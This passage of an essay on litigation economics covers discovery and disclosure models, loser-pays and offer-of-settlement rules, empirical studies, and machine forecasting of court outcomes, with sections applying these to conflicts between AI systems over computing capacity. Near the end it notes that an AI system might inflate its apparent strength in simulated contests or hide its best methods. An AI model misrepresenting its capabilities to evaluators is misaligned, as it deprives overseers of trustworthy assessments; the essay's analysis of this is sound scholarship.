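Silence may also mean that a party has no evidence to disclose, as Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half of the defendants in the example have lost their records. The plaintiff can't treat silence as proof of a weak defence, so it estimates its chance of winning against a silent defendant at about 54%. Defendants whose records show a 60% or 70% chance of losing stay silent and pay 54. Discovery could expose the records they are hiding, but it couldn't recover the lost ones.

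Even a party that can prove its strength may gain nothing by doing so. *An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (Sobel, 1989) models a dispute in which only the plaintiff knows how serious its injury is, and only the defendant knows how strong its defence is. Suppose the expected verdict is 70 if the injury is serious and the defence weak, 30 if the injury is minor and the defence strong, and 50 otherwise. Half the injuries are serious, 60% of the defences are weak, and a trial costs each side 10. In the simplest version of the model, the plaintiff makes one final demand.

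| | Without disclosure | If the defendant must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff with a minor injury | Demands 60; weak defendants pay and strong ones refuse | Demands 60 from weak defendants and 40 from strong ones; all pay |
| Plaintiff with a serious injury | Demands 80; half of weak defendants pay and strong ones refuse | Demands 80 from weak defendants and 60 from strong ones; half of each pay |
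| Cases tried | 55% | 25% |

Compulsory disclosure cuts the share of cases tried by more than half. The remaining trials happen because the defendant still can't tell whether the injury is serious. But a strong defendant would not volunteer its evidence. A trial costs it 40 or 60 in total, depending on the injury, and a plaintiff who sees the evidence demands exactly that amount. The plaintiff takes everything saved by avoiding trial, so even a small cost of producing the evidence deters the defendant from disclosing it. In a longer negotiation that Sobel also analyses, where the defendant makes an offer before it has to disclose, compulsory disclosure again reduces trials, helps plaintiffs and harms defendants.

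Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino showed in a 2005 model, described by Daughety and Reinganum, that the result depends on who makes the final offer. In the earlier signalling example, where the informed plaintiff made the demand, a plaintiff with an expected verdict of 50 would pay up to about 13 to prove its losses, because it could then settle for 60 instead of averaging 47. In the screening example, where the plaintiff was uninformed, defendants would pay nothing to disclose, but discovery would be worth 15 to the plaintiff. Forced disclosure therefore matters most when the uninformed side makes the final offer.

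Forced disclosure may be unnecessary even then if a party can prove part of what it knows. In the screening example, where the plaintiff's chance of winning lay between 30% and 70%, suppose a defendant can prove that the chance is below 50% without revealing the exact figure. The plaintiff does best by demanding 40 from defendants who prove this and 60 from the rest, and all of them pay. Full disclosure would also prevent every trial, but the plaintiff would collect 60 on average instead of 50.

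*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which the uninformed party would take all the gains from a deal if it learned everything. The informed party can then use voluntary disclosure to get virtually any payoff it could have obtained by committing in advance to a rule about what to reveal. But some equilibria leave it worse off than if it could not prove anything, so the effect of the option to disclose is hard to predict.

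### How discovery can raise costs or prevent settlements

A party can use discovery as pressure without learning anything. In the running example, where the settlement range runs from 50 to 70, suppose the plaintiff can spend 1 on a request that would cost the defendant 15 to answer. Until the defendant starts its search, the plaintiff would accept 49 and the defendant would pay up to 85. If they settle at the midpoint, the payment rises from 60 to 67. In general, the midpoint is

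*pJ* + (*C*<sub>d</sub> − *C*ₚ) / 2

so each side gains by threatening to impose costs on the other. The threat also widens the settlement range, which makes a trial less likely. Once the defendant has finished the search, however, it can't recover the 15 by settling, and the range returns to between 50 and 70.

Discovery can make some settlements fairer, but it can also cause trials. A party willingly shows evidence that its opponent is too optimistic, but it hides evidence that its opponent is too pessimistic. Suppose $100 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10. The plaintiff thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, while the defendant, having read an embarrassing memo, puts the plaintiff's chance at 55%. They can settle for anything between $30 and $65. If the memo comes out and the plaintiff overreacts, raising its estimate to 80%, it will want at least $70, and the case will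 go to trial.

Forced disclosure may also delay settlement. In a 1999 model by Joel Schrag, which Daughety and Reinganum describe, a plaintiff avoids making an early demand that only a negligent defendant would accept, because a refusal would convince the plaintiff that the defendant had been careful and leave little reason to investigate. Limiting the plaintiff's discovery in this model brings more early settlements, but limiting the defendant's brings fewer. Bernhardt and Xu (2014), in *The Optimal Extent of Discovery*, find that weaker defendants try to settle before discovery and stronger ones wait. Plaintiffs can therefore infer something about the defence from the timing of an offer, and they reject fewer offers. Informed defendants can benefit from limited discovery, contrary to Sobel's result.

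These models mostly assume that the evidence is genuine. In *Asking for information prior to settlement or trial*, Ayouni, Friehe and Gabuthy (2023) instead let the informed party misrepresent its case at a cost. They prove that mandatory disclosure then can't reveal everything, and that having no disclosure rule may cost society less and be fairer. If courts can't detect falsified records, a disclosure rule may lead parties to spend money on deception and still leave their opponents in doubt.

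### What happened when courts required more disclosure

Taiwan introduced a form of discovery in 2000. In *Does Discovery Promote Settlement?*, Huang (2009) used official data on more than 175,000 civil cases that ended between 1996 and 2006. The settlement rate rose consistently in all the district courts after the reform, which fits the view that private information causes trials. But the reform applied to the whole country, so other changes during the same years could also explain the rise. The new procedure was also much weaker than American discovery, and Chang and Hubbard's study treated Taiwan as lacking American-style discovery.

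An American pilot project produced less encouraging results. It required both sides in certain employment disputes to exchange specified information at the start of the case, without waiting for requests. The Federal Judicial Center's *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases* compared pilot cases with a random selection of similar cases outside the project. The pilot cases did not end sooner, and they settled or ended in other ways at about the same rates. The parties filed fewer discovery motions, however, which suggests that the exchange prevented some disputes over evidence.

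Lee and Cantone, who wrote the first evaluation, explain in *Pilot project for discovery protocols for employment cases alleging diverse action* that cases weren't assigned to the pilot at random, and the judges who chose to take part may have managed their cases differently from other judges. The researchers couldn't tell how often the parties complied, and some parties clearly postponed the exchange while they tried to settle. Ordinary discovery also compelled disclosure in the comparison cases, so the study tests whether earlier disclosure helps rather than whether forced disclosure does.

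A better experiment would randomly assign similar disputes to compulsory discovery or voluntary exchange, and record what each side disclosed before settling. If unravelling works well, the two groups should disclose similar evidence and settle about equally often. If Sobel is right, the compulsory group should settle more often and its plaintiffs should receive more. Researchers would also need to measure payments and legal costs, because discovery can change who gains from a settlement without preventing a trial. Laboratory experiments could vary the cost of proof, the chance that a party has no evidence, and which side makes the final offer.

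### Conditional disclosure between AI systems

Two AI systems in conflict may have no court that can compel disclosure, and a system that proves its strength may also expose its weak points. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. State B knows how strong its army is and which of two sites is its weak point. An inspection would reveal both to State A.

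Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by going to war, and B would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A thinks B is probably weak and offers it 20, the least a weak B would accept. A strong B expects 60 from fighting, so it refuses. If B allowed an inspection, A would offer 60, but it would also learn which of B's two sites is vulnerable and could attack it, leaving B with 45. B is therefore better off fighting. Without an inspection, A leaves both sites alone, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one.

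DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a program that the other side can check. B's program reveals B's strength only if A's program has committed to a peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and punishes A, in this case by fighting. If A's program meets the condition, A could give a strong B 70 and keep 30, and both would be 10 better off than in a war.

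Their main theorem is that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each party, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes every such outcome that can't be improved for one party without harming another. The result avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle because nobody has to rely on an unverified claim, but it requires strong assumptions:

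- Each party can prove its exact private information.
- Each program binds its owner, and the others can verify its commitments.
- The parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is.
- They can coordinate by using a shared random signal.

The theorem shows that agreement is possible, but the parties may still fail to reach it. Many divisions may satisfy the theorem's conditions, and programs that insist on different ones may punish each other.

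Two programs that each waited for the other to cooperate could also run forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that simulate each other and, with a small probability *ε*, cooperate unconditionally. A cheater can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but gains at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest possible payoff, or about 2% of that payoff if *ε* is 1%.

Sharing the program could reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other's full code and report only the resulting decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out information that the other side's program had refused to disclose. A neutral inspector could similarly examine B's forces and report only that B would win 70% of the time. Judges do something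 like this when they read disputed documents in private before deciding whether the other side may see them. But the inspector would have to limit the questions it answered, because a series of narrow answers could reveal the weak point.

Neither arrangement proves that the inspected code will control what the system does afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough, or able to commit themselves firmly enough, to meet their model's requirements. They also doubted that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

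## Whether making the loser pay brings more settlements

Courts can also influence settlement by changing who pays for a trial, without making either side reveal anything. Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs, while under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Most Western countries use some form of the English rule, although courts usually make the loser cover only the costs they consider reasonable. In a survey of the research, *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, Katz (1998) reports that practising lawyers tend to expect more settlements when the loser pays. The simplest versions of the optimism and private-information theories both predict fewer.

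### Why the English rule works like higher stakes

In the running example, the stakes are 100 and a trial costs each side 10. Under the American rule, the plaintiff ends up with 90 if it wins and −10 if it loses, a difference of 100. Under the English rule, it ends up with 100 or −20, a difference of 120. The difference for the defendant also rises from 100 to 120, since under the English rule it pays 120 if it loses and nothing if it wins. But a settlement still saves the two sides only 20 in total.

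Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, derive what this means for optimistic parties. Write *C* for the two sides' combined costs. The plaintiff now expects *P*ₚ*J* − (1 − *P*ₚ)*C* from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose *P*<sub>d</sub>(*J* + *C*). They go to trial if

(*P*ₚ − *P*<sub>d</sub>) × (*J* + *C*) > *C*

Under the English rule, the gap in estimates needed for a trial therefore falls from *C*/*J* (20 percentage points in the example) to *C*/(*J* + *C*) (about 17). Suppose the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 60% and the defendant puts it at 42%. Under the American rule, the plaintiff wants at least 50 and the defendant will pay up to 52, so they can settle. Under the English rule, the plaintiff wants at least 52 and the defendant will pay only 50.4, so they go to trial. Each side expects the other to pay most of the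 bill, so together they expect a trial to cost them 16.4 when it will cost 20.

In Bebchuk's screening model, where only the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, the English rule again replaces *C*/*J* with *C*/(*J* + *C*) in the formula for the plaintiff's best demand. If the chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 70%, the demand rises from 60 to 64 and the share of cases that go to trial rises from 50% to about 58%. The defendant's private knowledge now helps predict who will pay the costs as well as who will win. The most a defendant would pay therefore ranges from 36 to 84, instead of from 40 to 80, and the plaintiff gains more by holding out for a high payment.

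The additional trials involve defendants with weaker defences than those who would have gone to trial anyway. Katz attributes this point to Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld. In the example, plaintiffs' win rate at trial rises from 40% to about 42%.

### When the prediction fails

Both results assume that the two sides disagree about who will win. If they agree on that and only the size of the damages is uncertain, they also agree on who will probably pay the costs. With a 60% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to pay 8 of the 20 and the defendant 12, whatever the damages. The English rule then moves the settlement range up by 2 without changing its width. This is why Reinganum and Wilde's signalling model, in which only the plaintiff knows the size of its losses, predicts the same share of trials under either rule.

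The prediction may also fail when both sides have private information. In *Fee-shifting with Two-sided Asymmetric Information* (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno, 2015), each side finds one piece of evidence that it can't prove to the other before trial. They then bargain under Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid rule. If neither side is much better informed than the other, the cost rule changes how much they settle for but not how often they settle. Each side allows for what the other may know when it bids, so neither can exploit its private information as the defendant does in Bebchuk's model. The result depends on this bidding procedure and on evenly distributed evidence, so it may not hold for other kinds of negotiation.

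A third complication is that parties spend more on a trial when the loser pays. A plaintiff that expects to win with 90% probability expects to pay only 10 cents of each extra dollar it gives its lawyers, and winning is also worth more. Gong and McAfee, in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, conclude that lawyers always benefit from the English rule for this reason. Higher spending makes settlement more attractive. In the running example, if combined costs rose from 20 to 25, the threshold for a trial would return to 20 points.

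Katz estimated in 1987, from survey data on American lawsuits, that the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%. That would lift the threshold to 31 points, so more cases would settle, but each trial would waste much more money. John Hause found in a 1989 simulation that the English rule would produce more settlements, but John Donohue repeated the simulation with figures he considered more realistic and found more trials.

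The rule also affects which claims people bring. Suing for 100 is worthwhile under the American rule if the plaintiff's chance of winning is above 10%, and under the English rule if it is above about 17%. A plaintiff with a 15% chance would expect to gain 5 from a trial under the American rule but lose 2 under the English rule, so it would drop the claim under the English rule. The total number of trials could therefore fall even if the remaining claims settled less often. However, the English rule makes small claims with good evidence more attractive. For a claim of 15, the break-even chance falls from 67% to 57%.

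### Penalties for refusing a good offer

An offer-of-settlement rule penalises a party who refuses an offer and then does no better at trial. Under Rule 68 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff who refuses a defendant's formal offer and wins no more than that at trial must pay the costs incurred after the offer. These costs usually include small items such as filing and printing fees but not lawyers' fees, so most lawyers ignore the rule.

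England has long had a stronger version, because the costs a loser pays there include lawyers' fees. Under the older procedure, called payment into court, the defendant deposited the money it was offering with a court officer. Part 36 of the Civil Procedure Rules now lets either side make an offer without a deposit. A claimant who refuses an offer and does no better at trial normally pays the defendant's costs from the end of the period for accepting it, even after winning the case. A defendant who refuses a claimant's offer and does no better at trial can owe extra interest and an additional sum.

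Suppose both sides know that the defendant will lose, and the award is equally likely to be 40 or 80. Each side has spent nothing so far and would spend 10 on a trial. Under the ordinary English rule, the plaintiff expects 60 from a trial because the defendant will pay both sides' costs. The defendant then makes a formal offer of 50. If the plaintiff refuses and the award is 40, it must pay both sides' costs and keeps only 20, but if the award is 80, it keeps all 80. The plaintiff now expects only 50 from a trial, so it should accept the offer.

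The defendant gains what the plaintiff loses, so the most it would pay to avoid a trial falls from 80 to 70. The settlement range moves down by 10 and remains 20 wide. If the verdict can only be 100 or nothing, a formal offer of 50 changes nothing under the English rule, because the plaintiff beats the offer whenever it wins and would pay the costs anyway whenever it loses.

Spier (1994), in *Pretrial Bargaining and the Design of Fee-Shifting Rules*, found that Rule 68 brings more settlements when one side has private information about the damages, but fewer when the private information concerns the chance of winning. In the damages case, a defendant who raises its offer makes the plaintiff more likely to accept, and is also more likely to avoid paying its costs if the plaintiff refuses.

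Spier also worked out which cost rule would produce the most settlements. Under that rule, each side announces a figure before trial, and who pays the costs depends on how close the award is to each figure. Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno describe this as a threshold set by the parties' bids. The plaintiff pays the costs if the award is below the threshold, and the defendant pays if it is above. Suppose the plaintiff announces 80, the defendant announces 40, and the threshold is halfway between them at 60. If the court awards 65, the defendant pays the costs. If the plaintiff had announced 100, the threshold would have been 70 and the plaintiff would have paid. Exaggerating therefore makes a party more likely to pay the costs, which it does not do in ordinary bargaining.

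### Laboratory tests

Don Coursey and Linda Stanley compared three rules for dividing trial costs in a 1988 experiment at the University of Wyoming. Pairs of students bargained anonymously over 100 tokens that they could later exchange for cash. If they didn't agree, a random draw divided the tokens, and the pair lost 40 as the cost of the trial. Under the American rule, each student lost 20. Under the English rule, the student with the smaller share lost all 40. Under a version of Rule 68, the plaintiff lost all 40 if the draw gave them no more than the defendant's last offer, and otherwise the two students split the loss.

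The students settled more often under the English rule than under the American rule, and most often under the offer rule. Everyone in the experiment knew the odds of the draw, so there was no optimism or private information for the English rule to magnify, and the result only seems to contradict the theory. Katz notes that risk aversion can explain it, because the English rule makes a trial a bigger gamble.

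Other experiments found weaker effects. In the motorcycle-accident experiment, where the students were optimistic, McAdams reports that changing how the two sides divided the costs made no significant difference to settlement. Brian Main and Andrew Park tested offer-based rules in 2002 and found no significant effect on how often people settled.

### Florida's experiment with the English rule

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. The state's medical association supported the law, then supported its repeal after doctors lost several expensive cases. Two research teams have compared these claims with others from before and after that period, and found opposite results in their raw figures. Edward Snyder and James Hughes published the first study in 1990.

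| | Snyder and Hughes, English rule | Snyder and Hughes, American rule | Helland and Yoon, English rule | Helland and Yoon, American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that plaintiffs dropped | 54% | 44% | 33% | 36% |
| Settlements, as a share of the rest | 88% | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Court decisions, as a share of all claims | 6% | 11% | 17% | 13% |

Snyder and Hughes found that, among similar claims that plaintiffs did not drop, the English rule made a trial more likely, as the optimism view predicts. They concluded that trials became rarer overall because plaintiffs dropped many claims that would otherwise have reached court.

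Helland and Yoon used more records but included only claims filed in court, which partly explains their lower drop rates. They also counted cases that a judge decided without a trial as court decisions. When they imitated the earlier sample, they still found fewer settlements under the English rule (73% against 83%). They suspect the earlier study was misleading because some of its American-rule cases came from the mid-1970s, when settlement was less common under any rule. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference of 5 or 10 points between periods could also have other causes.

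The evidence that stronger claims survived is more consistent. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, returned to the Florida data to study verdicts. Plaintiffs won 22% of trials under the English rule and 11% under the American rule. The average judgment, counting defeats as zero, was $69,390 under the English rule and $25,190 under the American rule.

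These comparisons could mislead if the English rule sent different cases to trial. Helland and Yoon therefore assumed that about a fifth of the English-rule trials would have settled under the American rule, and calculated the results both as if those cases had the highest awards and as if they had the lowest. This put the median award to winning plaintiffs between $334,639 and $685,172 under the English rule, compared with $225,071 under the American rule. The average settlement was also higher under the English rule. But they also assumed that the English rule never makes a case settle that would otherwise have gone to trial, so their method can't test whether the rule discourages settlement.

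Florida tested a modified English rule. Its law included an offer-of-settlement procedure and excused insolvent losers from paying the winner's costs. Poor plaintiffs could therefore benefit from the rule while bearing little of its risk.

### New Jersey's stronger offer rule

New Jersey lets either side make a formal settlement offer, and in 1994 it removed a $750 cap on the lawyers' fees included in the penalty for refusing one. Suppose a plaintiff offers to accept $50,000, the defendant refuses, and the court awards $65,000. Because the award is more than 20% above the offer, the defendant also owes 8% interest and the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees since the refusal. If those fees are $15,000 and the interest runs for a year, the defendant pays $85,200 in total, compared with $70,950 under the old cap. An award of $58,000 would have triggered no penalty because it is less than 20%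 above the offer.

Yoon and Baker (2006), in *Offer-of-Judgment Rules and Civil Litigation*, studied 41,545 suits that one large insurer defended between 1992 and 1997, mostly over car accidents. They compared the change in New Jersey with the change in five nearby states that kept weak rules or had none. New Jersey suits became 2.3 months (about 7%) shorter relative to the others, and the insurer's legal fees fell by $1,173 (about 20%) per suit. Payments to plaintiffs did not change significantly. The evidence for lower fees is weaker than the evidence for shorter suits, because the estimated saving was only $825 and not statistically significant before Yoon and Baker adjusted for the type of claim.

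The settlement rate stayed at about 99%, so the stronger rule had almost no room to increase it. The rule seems mainly to have brought forward settlements that would have happened anyway. It saved the most time in small cases, as one would expect if the threat of paying legal fees was responsible. Suits that ended in payments of up to $7,500 became 4.6 months shorter, while those above $25,000 showed no significant change. In the smaller cases, the insurer spent more on its lawyers than it paid to plaintiffs. The insurer's records did not show which parties had made formal offers, so Yoon and Baker could not check whether cases with such offers settled fastest.

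### Cost rules for AI parties

If two AI systems disagree about which would win, making the loser pay would probably make settlement harder. The Wyoming experiment is weak evidence against this, because its result probably depended on people's dislike of risk, which AI systems may not share. If the systems agree on who would win but disagree about the amount, a penalty tied to their offers is more promising. Spier's rule would be easy to administer, since the systems could submit sealed figures that the adjudicator would open only after deciding.

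A system that can't pay the other side's costs weakens the English rule, as insolvent plaintiffs did in Florida. In the running example, if the two sides split the gains from settling equally, a plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning would settle for 60 under the American rule and 62 under the English rule. If the plaintiff could pay only its own costs, it would settle for 66. Suing would also be worthwhile for it with only a 9% chance of winning, so the rule would no longer discourage weak claims. The adjudicator could prevent this by requiring each system, or the company that runs it, to deposit enough to cover both sides' costs before the case began.

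Deposits of money would not influence a system that doesn't care about money. Suppose two systems contest computing capacity worth 100 to each, and legal costs of 20 matter to them only as much as losing 2 units of that capacity. They would go to trial whenever their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differed by more than about 2 percentage points, and the choice between the American and English rules would make almost no difference. The same would be true if trials became very cheap. For a cost rule to matter, the loser would have to give up something it valued, such as computing time.

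The English rule could also encourage AI systems to spend too much on winning. Charles Plott showed in 1987 that the rule has no effect on spending if the parties can't influence the verdict, but that spending grows without limit if the verdict depends only on their efforts. An adjudicator could limit this spending by capping the costs a winner can recover, or by doing more of the investigation itself.

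Letting the systems choose their own cost rule would not necessarily solve these problems. Suppose the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%. Under the American rule, each expects to pay 10 in costs. Under the English rule, the plaintiff expects to pay 6 and the defendant 8. Both would therefore choose the English rule, and the least the plaintiff would accept would then exceed the most the defendant would pay by 16 instead of 10.

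## How well machines forecast the outcome of a case

A forecast helps the parties to a dispute only if they have it before the decision. Many computer models that "predict" court decisions learned from the text of the judgment, or from the court's description of the facts in it. A judge who has decided for the plaintiff will tend to describe the facts in a way that supports the ruling, so a model can infer the result from the description. Such a model may classify decided cases accurately without showing what a party could have known when deciding whether to settle.

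The timing of a decision can also reveal its outcome. In 2017 Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported that their model had correctly classified 70% of US Supreme Court cases across nearly two centuries. But its inputs included when the Court decided each case, which nobody knows in advance.

### Ordinary lawsuits

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a study of 102,721 American civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022. Their model made a new forecast at each filing, estimating the chances of a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement. Its inputs excluded the document that recorded the outcome and anything filed later. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

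The method forecasts a case from the outcomes of similar earlier cases, much as an experienced lawyer does. A language model first answers a fixed list of questions about each filing and writes a short summary. Software then converts the text of the record so far into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar facts and arguments get similar numbers. It uses these numbers to find the 10, 50 or 1,000 earlier cases most like the current one and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. A standard statistical model combines these win rates with other information, such as the type of claim, the rulings so far, and the past results of the judge and law firms. The win rates in similar cases were the most useful information, while the data on the judge and law firms added little.

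The model's forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When it put the probability of a plaintiff win above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it put the probability of a loss that high, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one forecast in twenty had a probability that high.

A forecaster with an accuracy of only 61% can still be useful in bargaining, because the parties need the right probability rather than a correct prediction of who wins. In the running example, the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, so anyone who predicts a win will be wrong 40% of the time, but parties who know that probability can still settle for between 50 and 70. A useful forecast also has to separate strong claims from weak ones. A forecaster who gives every claim the average chance of winning is calibrated but doesn't do this.

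Two features of the study make its forecasts harder to use in a negotiation. Recorded settlements made up only 34% of its cases, but many private settlements appear in court records only as dismissals, which Lera and colleagues had to count as losses. Some confident forecasts of a "loss" may therefore concern cases in which the defendant paid. The model also treats settlement as a possible outcome, whereas the settlement range depends on what would happen without a settlement. If a forecast gives 70% to settlement, 20% to a win and 10% to a loss, the plaintiff would not necessarily win two thirds of the time at trial, because tried cases differ from settled ones.

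### Why more documents don't sharpen the forecast

Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃)

where the three *p* terms are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80. Injury claims and other torts were the most predictable. Business, intellectual-property and property disputes were the least.

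Average entropy rose from 0.77 for the earliest filings to 0.88 for the latest because the cases that were easier to predict ended sooner. Among cases with the same final number of documents, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout, so cases did not become harder to predict over time.

This is surprising, because new evidence should on average reduce a good forecaster's uncertainty. Either the filings contained little information relevant to the outcome, or the model couldn't use what they contained. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the model blended the text of all the filings so far, which may have diluted the effect of a decisive document. A stronger language model that read the whole record might do better.

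The full model's extra information also helped least in the least predictable cases, where the parties would most need it. A simpler model, which lacked the text of the filings and the histories of judges and lawyers, was right 58% of the time. In the most predictable cases the two models rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the least predictable cases they disagreed 45% of the time, and when they did, they were right about equally often.

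Settlement was most common at moderate uncertainty. About a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of filings with low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third of the most uncertain. The lower share among the most uncertain filings fits the optimism view, since the parties have more room to disagree. But that view also implies that clear cases should settle easily. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never really contested, because the defendant defaults or the judge dismisses a hopeless claim.

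They also warn that part of the pattern comes from the measure. A forecast with the highest possible entropy by definition gives settlement a one-third chance, and most near-certain forecasts are of wins or losses. A calibrated model could therefore produce a similar curve regardless of why the parties settled. Measuring only the uncertainty between a win and a loss would remove this problem. Until someone does that, I would not count the curve as evidence for any theory of settlement.

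### The US Supreme Court

The Supreme Court's nine justices review lower courts' decisions and, in simple terms, affirm or reverse them. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained an openly available language model, Llama 3.1, on about 14 years of the Court's cases and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model used the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of oral argument, in which the justices question both sides' lawyers. It estimated each justice's chance of voting to reverse. A simulation then estimated the chance that the Court would reverse by drawing the nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for justices who tend to vote together.

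| | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Human crowd | About 80% | 76% |
| Always predicting reversal | 65% | 73% |

The human crowd came from FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction contest. Its members could read commentary and wait until just before the decision to predict, while the model could use only information available by the end of oral argument. But the term had only 56 cases. The model predicted 46 correctly, five more than always predicting reversal would have and three or four more than the crowd.

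Without information from oral argument, the model predicted case outcomes slightly less accurately than always guessing reversal would. Its advantage therefore came from a hearing held late in the dispute, after the parties had paid for most of the work.

To test calibration, Stiglitz sorted the votes into ten groups by forecast probability and compared each group's average forecast with the share of votes to reverse. The typical gap was about 6 percentage points. Stiglitz also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a reversal, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases. Always forecasting reversal with certainty would score 0.35 on votes, but that is easy to beat. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score 0.23, and giving every case a 73% chance would score 0.20. The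 model's forecasts therefore contain some information about individual cases, though less than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

In the running example, an error of 6 points would move the settlement from 60 to 66, still within the range of 50 to 70. With stakes of 1,000 and the same costs, the same error would move the proposed payment by 60, putting it well outside the range, which would still be only 20 wide.

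Stiglitz used other language models to extract information from the filings. Those models' training data may have included news of the decisions, which could have leaked into the forecasts. Stiglitz has since deployed the forecasting model on the following term in real time, which reduces that risk.

The forecasts also provide a new test of Priest and Klein's claim that litigated cases tend to be close. A 50% win rate is weak evidence for the claim, because half the cases could have been certain wins and half certain losses. Stiglitz instead looked at the forecast probabilities, which clustered somewhat above 50% and averaged about 65%. Few cases were ones that either side was sure to lose. Stiglitz sees this as broad support for Priest and Klein even though the average is above 50%, because the Court chooses its own cases and prefers those it expects to reverse.

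I am less persuaded, because a model that used only the overall reversal rate would produce the same result. It would give every case a 73% chance of reversal, so no case would look like a certain loss. Stiglitz also had no forecasts for cases that settled before reaching the Court, so the test can't separate the effect of the parties' choices from that of the justices' choices.

### General-purpose language models

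*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading language models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the Supreme Court's next term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of the accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment. A forecaster can get many votes right without understanding the case, just by knowing that certain justices tend to vote together.

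Feldman (2026) points out in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that a model may predict most of the votes in a case but miss the ones that decide it. In a 5–4 decision, a model that predicts eight of the nine votes correctly still gets the winner wrong if the ninth vote was in the majority.

The four models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes the same error in an informal test on the previous term, in which an AI model given the briefs predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous when 42% were. This mistake is serious for a party deciding whether to settle, because the narrow ground may favour the side that would lose the political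 argument.

Newer systems may do better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, on general questions about future events. For this comparison, the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. The comparison is also not a test on lawsuits, where much of the relevant evidence may never become public.

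### Forecasting a contest with no earlier cases

Lera and colleagues could not tell whether hard cases were hard because the law did not dictate an answer or because the record lacked facts that the parties knew. The difference affects whether parties will accept an award based on a forecast. Both sides can accept one if they face the same uncertainty, but a side that knows its case is much stronger than forecast will refuse.

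A fight between two AI systems over computing capacity might involve no law, but hidden capabilities would hinder forecasting as much as hidden evidence does in a lawsuit. A better forecasting method would not solve this problem unless the forecaster could inspect the systems.

The lack of earlier cases would be at least as serious a problem. The civil-litigation model relied mainly on similar cases that courts had already resolved, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained it on some states and tested it on others. Even the Supreme Court model had about a thousand decisions to learn from. A model forecasting the first contests between AI systems would have no comparable record, and each new generation of systems could make the existing record out of date.

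*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which works best with plenty of recurring data, from forecasting by judgment, which can start from a few facts. A new kind of contest would call for judgment, and the ForecastBench results suggest that AI systems are now good at it. But it would be hard to show that their forecasts are reliable in this setting. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the challenger a 70% chance in each of 20 contests, the challenger could easily win anywhere from 11 to 17 of them. Measuring the true win rate to within 5 percentage points would take more than 300 contests.

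Simulated fights could supply those numbers using far fewer resources than real ones. But a system would have reason to make itself look strong in the simulation if it expected the results to determine its award, and to hide its best methods if it expected a real fight.

Forecasts can also change the behaviour they predict. Stiglitz worries that parties will stop bringing cases that a model predicts they will lose, so courts will have fewer chances to reconsider old rules. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, even the lawyer Thurgood Marshall doubted that the Court was ready to overturn its precedent, and a model trained on past decisions would probably have forecast defeat. Later models would also have fewer new decisions to train on.

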